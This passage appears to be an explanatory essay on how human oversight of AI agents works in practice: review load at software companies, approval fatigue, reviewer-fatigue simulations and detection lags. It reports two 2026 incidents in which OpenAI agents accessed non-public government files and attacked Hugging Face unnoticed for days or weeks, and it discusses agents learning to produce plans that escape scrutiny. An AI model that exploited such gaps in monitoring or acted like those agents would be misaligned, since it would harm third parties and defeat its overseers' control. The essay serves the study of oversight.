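| A fast monitor removes the gain from violating | Little or none | Violating stops paying before she reacts |
| Signals are noisy, she pools them, and the agent is very patient | Helps in theory | One threat covers several periods, with fewer mistaken punishments |
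| Signals are noisy and the agent is impatient | Harms | A pooled punishment comes too late or too rarely |
| Lags vary more around the same average | Harms in theory | The first report tends to arrive sooner, so she pools less evidence |
| Reports reach the players at different times, within a known limit | None if they are patient enough | They can wait and keep separate threads |
| People see each other's choices but respond more slowly | Harms in experiments | Defecting pays for longer |
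| People see noisy signals in 15-second blocks | Harmed in Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment | Fewer players began by cooperating |

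## How far human review lags behind AI agents in practice

The lags and checking rates in the shop example are invented. Researchers have started to measure real ones, mostly at software companies, where nearly every change leaves a dated record. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added to the shared code. The records show how many pull requests people review, but not how many harmful ones they miss.

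### Twice as many proposals for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of those pull requests to AI.

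The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
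| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

In the inspection models, a check either happens or it doesn't, so the audit probability is easy to define. Here the probability depends on what counts as a check, because someone who approves a change without commenting may have read all of it or none of it. The probability fell by about a quarter if every human review counts, and by almost half if only reviews with a comment count.

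The measured harm was small. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about faults that reviewers miss, because people undo only the faults they notice.

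He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and, after allowing for company-wide changes, estimated a gain of about 1.46-fold. They treat their estimates as an upper bound because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Another limitation is that developers chose when to start using AI.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and that share hardly changed after early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Among developers classed as "fleet operators", which suggests many agents per person, that rate fell from about 50% to under 30%. Comments per thousand lines dropped by more than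 half for both kinds of pull request, although longer changes would lower that figure even if reviewers left as many comments as before.

Studies differ on whether AI-written changes take longer to merge than human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

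The companies that build the agents describe the same bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder, though the company says this overstates the real gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research platform. If each agent took one action a minute, a hypothetical rate, a thousand people each making 100 checks a day could check about 0.2% of the actions. But Anthropic gave the number of agents, not actions, and many of the actions may be simulations or reads that nobody needs to check.

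### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which suggests that approval can become a habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

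The 97% figure can't show how common this is. Suppose one request in a hundred deserves a refusal. A careful user who refuses all of those, and 2% of the harmless ones by mistake, approves 97% of requests. A user who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the requests that deserved a refusal. To tell the two users apart, Anthropic would have to know which requests were harmful.

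Many users stop approving individual actions. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, though they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

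Watching an agent work helps only if the user reacts before the turn ends. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will usually come back to a finished turn. The longest turns give the user more time to react, but watching them takes more patience. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

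### What reviewers actually look at

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, drafting plans with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, probably because small tasks finished quickly, and relied on reviewing the result.

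The developers took shortcuts to save time when reviewing the agent's work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and the files the agent had changed, looking for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the two agreed. This check helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

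Each shortcut misses some errors. The change without the discount-code box would get past all of them if the plan didn't mention the box and no test covered it.

Corrections add to the review load because an agent that fixes one fault may alter other parts of the code, so several developers felt they had to review everything again. An engineer who can read thirty changes a day gets through only ten proposals if each takes three rounds. Unlike developers who took shortcuts, one participant read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked.

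Dhanorkar and colleagues studied only 17 people, so they can show that these practices exist but not how common they are. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026 at one multinational software company. Newman, Bird and colleagues asked developers with experience from before people wrote code with AI what had changed since then.

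| Change since AI-assisted coding began | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Feeling mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

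The last two rows are consistent with a fast planner whose proposals look good. Written descriptions have improved, but more reviewers report an increase in subtle code errors than report a decrease. These reviews also involve an intermediary between the agent and the supervisor, a person who submits the agent's code without fully understanding it. Some reviewers described colleagues who passed the reviewers' questions on to an agent.

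In the survey, 71% also said that when reviewing they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This could be a sensible division of labor, since 78% thought AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought the tools had made them faster. But developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the first to turn to AI.

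Only 9% of the people who received the survey gave a usable response, and those who find review exhausting may have been more likely to answer. The results also cover only what reviewers noticed and felt, so they leave out any subtle errors that reviewers missed.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Game-theoretic models usually assume that a check finds the same share of violations no matter how many checks the supervisor has already done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this share falls as checks accumulate. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over in the rare cases when she must.

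People often accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially when working slightly outside their specialty. Early work on essay writing found lower brain connectivity in people who used language models. For coding agents, much of the evidence is developers' own reports of boredom and lost attention.

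Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if a company treats approvals as a sign of good work when training an agent, tired reviewers could end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent's next proposals would then get less scrutiny, and it could more easily find plans that look good. They present this as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

A skeptic could reply that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how fast a reviewer's accuracy falls over a day or a year, and the evidence supports expecting a decline more than it supports any particular rate.

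### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what one assumed rate of decline would do. A program scores 125 possible agent actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes during the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. After ℓ reviews, the reliability is

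*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review, 40% at the 55th and 20% from the 65th onward. If dangerous actions were evenly spread among the 125 actions, this reviewer would miss about 52% of them. In the simulation, which uses a particular set of actions, the reviewer missed 57%.

Sending fewer actions keeps the reviewer fresher, but the program then lets some dangerous actions through by itself. The lowest total lies in between.

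| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the program sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's simulation used no human reviewers, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people. The result that sending every action for review does worse follows largely from that choice. For example, the simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue. If five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each took 25 actions, they would catch every dangerous one, and sending every action for review would be best.

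The test set also deliberately favors hard cases. Of its 125 actions, 83 count as dangerous, while most requests to a real coding agent are probably routine. The simulation is still a useful warning about rules that require human approval for every action, because a supervisor who must approve everything may have little attention left for the action that matters. The best share of actions for real reviewers to check is unknown.

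### Detection lags in two incidents

When an agent acts without waiting for approval, the supervisor's detection lag matters more than her reading speed. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long that lag can be.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to later accounts in OpenAI's technical report and the press. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and a week after it ended.

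| Incident | Action | Supervisor learned of its agents' role | Lag from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |

In both cases, OpenAI did not know its agents were behind the action until it was over, so the company could only limit the consequences. A short holding period would hardly have helped, because nobody would have reviewed the action before the period ended.

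Two incidents can't establish a typical lag. Companies are more likely to publish serious cases than minor ones they caught within seconds, which makes lags look longer. But actions that nobody has discovered yet have no recorded lag, and leaving them out makes lags look shorter. Estimating the distribution of lags would require companies to report every case they find, including when the action happened, when they discovered it and when their response took effect.

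### Where people are still needed, and where software is quicker

Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. In its own account, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, though available computing power had also grown.

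Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people's expertise in their field still improved the agent's work.

Each intervention gives a person a chance to notice something wrong, so a long task doesn't necessarily run unsupervised for long stretches. But an agent that gets stuck stops because it can't continue, not because it is deferring to a person as in the off-switch game. The point where it stops may be far from the point where its plan becomes harmful. The coding agent, for example, could finish a change that drops the discount-code box without getting stuck.

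Automated checks can shorten the detection lag. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs would have been found before release. However, this was a test in hindsight on known failures, and it doesn't measure how often the reviewer objects to sound code. Such false alarms use up the time of the people who read them.

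In Claude Code's auto mode, software handles the approvals. Anthropic, which sells the product, says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested, and has made it the default on several plans. If 97% approval mostly reflects habit, manual review may be easy to outperform. Among business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, so an automated check can react faster while also giving human reviewers more to read.

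### What the models assume and what the data cover

The evidence is strongest for the simplest assumptions about volume, but it is still missing for most of the quantities that determine whether a check deters or stops an agent.

| Assumption | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|
| Proposals grow faster than human checks | Supported at one company in detail, and by reports from others |
| Checking takes effort, so busy supervisors check less thoroughly | Supported by review records and by what reviewers report |
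| The person approving knows less than she needs to | Supported by interviews and the survey, but without a measure of the harm |
| A supervisor may learn of an action only after it has ended | Shown in two incidents, with no estimate of how often it happens |
| A check finds a known share of harmful plans | Not measured |
| Accuracy falls with each review at a known rate | Not measured; the simulation assumes a curve |
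| Agents comply more when the audit probability rises | Not measured by these studies |
| Agents ask when, and only when, asking helps the supervisor | Not measured by these studies |

A company could measure the share of harmful plans that a check catches by planting known faults among real proposals, a technique Mitchell and colleagues recommend and call canaries. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted faults, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. Comparing detection rates for faults planted early and late in the day would show how quickly reviewers tire. The planted faults would have to resemble the ones an agent's search turns up, since reviewers who catch every obvious error may still overlook a missing box on an older phone.
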